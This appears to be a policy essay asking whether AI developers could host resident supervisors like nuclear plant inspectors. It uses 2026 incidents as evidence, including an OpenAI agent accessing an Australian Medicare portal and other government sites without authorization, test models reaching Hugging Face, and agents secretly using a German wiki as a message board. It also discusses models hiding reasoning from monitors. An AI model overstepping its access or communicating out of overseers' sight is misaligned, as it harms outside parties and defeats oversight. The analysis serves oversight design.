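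This is a serious limitation for Premise 4, and the people who raised it want the audits to happen. Nuclear inspectors can't rule out deception either, as shown by the false statements Davis-Besse's operator made about the reactor's vessel head. But anyone who looked at the vessel head could have seen the corroded steel, whereas an AI auditor depends much more on records that the company or its models produced.

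### A resident inspector's tasks at a developer

A supervisor could walk through a data center, as a resident inspector walks through a nuclear plant, and check the guards, the locks and who has access to the machines. This would help prevent theft but reveal nothing about how a model behaves. A closer counterpart to the plant walk is looking through the company's live systems to see which training runs are in progress, what its agents have permission to do and which safeguards are on. This would still miss some problems that a resident inspector might notice by chance, such as a puddle, because someone searching a computer system mostly finds what they searched for.

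Reading logs is the inspection task that transfers best from nuclear plants to AI developers. Instead of operators' logbooks, a supervisor would read records of training runs, agents' actions and alerts from the company's monitoring systems. Operators write logbooks for other people to read, but a developer's agents produce records far faster than anyone can read them, so supervisors would have to choose which ones to check. NRC inspectors use risk models to make that choice, but AI supervisors have no comparable model.

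**Watching tests.** A resident inspector who watches a company test an emergency pump can see whether it delivers enough water. A supervisor could watch a developer test a model and repeat some of the tests, but a good result is harder to interpret because the model may behave differently in use. The federal testing center already runs its own tests, but a supervisor inside the company could also see what the developer did with its results. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer softened or withheld unfavorable findings.

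The NRC's mock attacks on plants also have a close counterpart in a proposal for AI oversight. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven security regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, to design several options for AI. The strictest includes in-person inspections and penetration testing, in which government specialists try to break into a developer's systems.

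There is no technical obstacle to supervisors attending meetings. It would be useful for them to attend when managers decide whether to release a model, review security or discuss an incident, because they could hear why the company accepted a risk. Managers might respond by settling difficult matters beforehand. Financial firms face a similar temptation, and rules prohibit their employees from discussing business on personal accounts so that supervisors can read what they write, but no rule prevents employees from talking privately in person.

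The NRC's resident inspectors take safety concerns from plant workers in confidence, and an AI supervisor could do the same. These reports might matter more at an AI developer, where problems leave fewer physical signs. Employees may be willing to talk. In July 2026, according to AI Frontiers, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

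An AI supervisor's job would differ most from a resident inspector's in responding to events. A reactor accident starts at the plant, where the inspector can go and look, but an AI agent can cause damage on someone else's computers in another country, and the developer may not know about it.

### The Medicare incident as a test

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending tried to obtain non-public data from an Australian health institute. When that failed, it retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released in parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

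In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation. The company named four affected agencies, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

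The Medicare portal is the best documented of these cases. The dates in the table are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
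| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office has learned of the incident | 92 |

The breach happened between 4 and 5 a.m. in Australia, which was late morning in San Francisco. A supervisor at OpenAI's offices would probably have been at work and noticed nothing. OpenAI found the incident only through a later review of billions of training and evaluation runs. At one run a minute, a person would need about 8,000 working years to read a billion of them.

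That review followed another incident, in July, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability accessed Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, described the episode in a public notice. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI took a week to notice what one of its agents was doing. A supervisor who relied on the company's alerts would have noticed just as late.

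A supervisor could have made the most difference in the 29 days after August 12, when anyone with access to OpenAI's incident records could have learned of the breach and asked why nobody had told Australia. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, and that it later said it should have shared its early findings sooner. The company also stayed quiet for weeks about agents that were using a German wiki as a message board, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

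The supervisor would most likely have been an American official, but the affected government was Australia's. Supervisors generally promise to keep a company's information confidential, so this one would have needed authority to warn Australia. The United States would have had its own reasons to ask questions, because OpenAI's models had also engaged with American government websites, according to MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

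Australia was mostly responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security reports from the public, and the agency took almost 36 hours to read the message. A supervisor might have known a better person to contact.

A rule requiring prompt reporting could have saved the same 29 days for much less money. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November the Australian government announced plans for an AI regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify it rapidly of cybersecurity incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting. The delay in telling Australia is therefore weak evidence for supervision under Wills's first condition.

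The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach are better evidence for having supervisors inside the company, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A supervisor could have asked beforehand what would stop an agent in training from attacking an outside website, and how soon anyone would find out. Inspectors asked the same kind of question about the flood plan at Fort Calhoun. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training at once if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. A supervisor could therefore have demanded this remedy, although the question is easier to think of now than it would have been in May.

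A supervisor could also have helped establish what happened. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to a service that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to break in. But OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its model had made the server carry out instructions and created a test file on it, which sounds like more than following a link. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. A supervisor who had read them could have given an independent account.

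### Judging safety without an agreed measure

Nuclear regulators can estimate how likely a reactor is to suffer core damage in a year, and banks have standard measures of how much they might lose. There is no agreed equivalent for an AI model, so a supervisor could have complete access to a developer and still not know whether its latest model was safe.

Defenders of supervision reply that supervisors mostly judge how a company manages its risks and let the company assess the risks itself. They could check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring covers agents in training, and whether anyone can stop a release when the sales department objects. Detailed rules are also harder to write without a measure, which is a reason to prefer supervisors with discretion.

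The reply is only partly convincing. The NRC thought well of the company that ran Davis-Besse until workers found the hole. Sound procedures are good evidence of safety only if somebody can compare them with results, and in AI the clearest results so far are incidents. Supervisors could probably recognize a careless developer but would have much more trouble confirming that a careful one was safe.

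### Work that moves around

A reactor stays in one place, but an AI developer's employees can work from anywhere, and its models run in many data centers, often on other companies' machines. This matters little for most purposes, because supervisors can read records of the work remotely. Being on site still helps supervisors hold confidential interviews and examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, without copying them.

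Work the developer hasn't disclosed is a bigger problem. AI Frontiers suggests getting production and sales records from the leading chip makers, comparing them with the computing power that known projects declare, and checking satellite images and electricity use for anything undeclared. These checks take place outside the developer, so they would require a separate group. The NRC has no similar group for power reactors because nobody could run a reactor in secret.

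### Finding experts and keeping them independent

Few people understand frontier models well enough to question their developers, and AI companies pay such people far more than the government does. Wills suggests agencies can attract some of them by offering public service and real decision-making power. That may work for a few dozen people. After Australia announced its regulator, Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the plan's qualified professionals were supposed to come from.

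Private auditing firms could pay higher salaries, but they would recruit from the same small group. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in the number of auditors as one of the main things their plan needs.

Scarcity also makes capture more likely. A supervisor may go easy on a company in the hope of getting a job there, or may come to see things as its employees do. Discretion makes this worse because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lenient decision was reasonable. Regulators can rotate supervisors between companies, have colleagues review their decisions, and make them wait several years before joining a company they oversaw.

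These remedies are harder to apply to a handful of AI developers than to 54 nuclear sites. Supervisors would have few companies to rotate among, and those companies are the obvious employers for many specialists. A long waiting period would also discourage the people most likely to accept a temporary government post, including those the President's science adviser hopes to recruit for short tours of duty. Horizontal examinations are more promising. If one team asks all five developers the same question, an answer that a friendly supervisor accepted at one of them will stand out.

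Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest when the company they examine pays them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and standardize their contracts so developers could not shop for a lenient firm. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

### Trade secrets and model weights

Supervisors who can read a developer's code and messages could leak them, and a regulator that stores this material becomes a target for hackers. AI Frontiers argues that supervision would add little risk, because employees already move between companies, research ideas spread quickly, and governments can steal most of what they want. This argument is somewhat persuasive for secrets that are already easy to steal, but it is a poor reason to make theft easier, and it would not reassure a company that mainly worries about a domestic rival.

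It is better to limit what leaves the building by having supervisors examine the weights and other sensitive material on the developer's own machines. Brundage and colleagues propose this arrangement for a few members of an audit team. Supervisors rarely need a copy of the weights, since they can learn most of what they want to know by reading logs and questioning staff. Keeping sensitive material on site is the strongest practical reason to give supervisors a room at the developer's offices, although the example of banks shows that supervision doesn't generally require one.

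### Using AI to read the records

Supervisors could handle the volume of records at an AI developer more easily if software did most of the reading. FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers, already uses algorithms to search securities trades for signs of manipulation. Under whole-lab inspection, AI agents would search the company's data and pass suspicious items to human inspectors. A small team could then cover far more than the NRC's resident inspectors do, which would make staff numbers an even less reliable guide to how much a team could oversee.

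Inspectors would have to trust the agents, though. AI Frontiers suggests using the developer's own agents or "trusted external AIs". The developer's agents might have the same faults the inspectors were looking for, and the most capable outside model would probably belong to a competitor.

The records could also become less informative. A model's written reasoning, which companies have already shown to outside evaluators, is among the most useful of them. If a model could solve a hard problem without writing out its steps, or could control what the written steps revealed, its reasoning would provide less information to an inspector and to any software that processed it first.

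An AI supervisor would need fewer people to read logs than one might expect from their volume, but more people to test whether the monitoring software works. The testers could plant examples of forbidden behavior in the logs and count how many the software catches, much as the NRC tests a plant's guards with a mock attack. These tests would require researchers as well as inspectors, and the researchers would have to repeat them as new models replaced the ones already tested.
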